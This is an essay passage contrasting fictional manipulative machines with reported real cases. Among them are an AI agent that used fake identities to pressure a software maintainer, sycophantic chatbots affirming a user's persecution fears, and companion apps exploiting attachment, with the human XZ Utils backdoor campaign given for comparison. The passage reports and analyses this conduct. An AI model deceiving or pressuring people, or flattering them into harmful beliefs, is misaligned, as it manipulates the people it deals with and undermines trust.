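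In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. The maintainer, who decides which changes go into the software, did not give in.

This case resembles the fictional plots more closely than the others do, because the system itself used deception to influence a particular person. It may count as intentional manipulation under the less demanding definition of intent that researchers use. That doesn't mean the agent wanted to hurt the maintainer, who was an obstacle to another goal.

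People have succeeded with the same tactic. Before 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan spent over two years helping with XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that its maintainer was too slow. The maintainer gave Jia Tan more control, and Jia Tan later added a hidden way into other people's computers. An engineer noticed it in March 2024, before it had spread widely. One refusal therefore doesn't prove that maintainers are safe from an agent that persists for longer.

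### Hostile plans and eager helpers

In fiction, a machine that manipulates someone's mind usually has a plan. Most of the people in the cases above used a system trained to be helpful and agreeable. "Liar!" is still the story closest to these cases, but the robot Herbie could read minds and knew when it was lying. A chatbot that agrees with a frightened man that he is being persecuted may have no information except what he has typed.

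Any harm from companion apps falls somewhere between accidental and planned, because a company can profit from a user's attachment without wishing them harm. In *AfrAId*, a similar attachment leads to murder and blackmail, while the measured effect of the apps' tactics is about a minute of extra conversation. *Her* is closer to what happened when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, although GPT-4o's users lost it because of a product decision, not because it chose to leave as Samantha does. Some of them campaigned successfully to get it back.

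The contrast with fiction may partly reflect what researchers can see. They can read the complete transcript of a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, but people who run covert campaigns try to hide the evidence. Intentions can also change as evidence accumulates. OpenAI could reasonably call its April 2025 update a mistake, but a company that released a similar model now, knowing what that update did, would find it harder to call the harm an accident.
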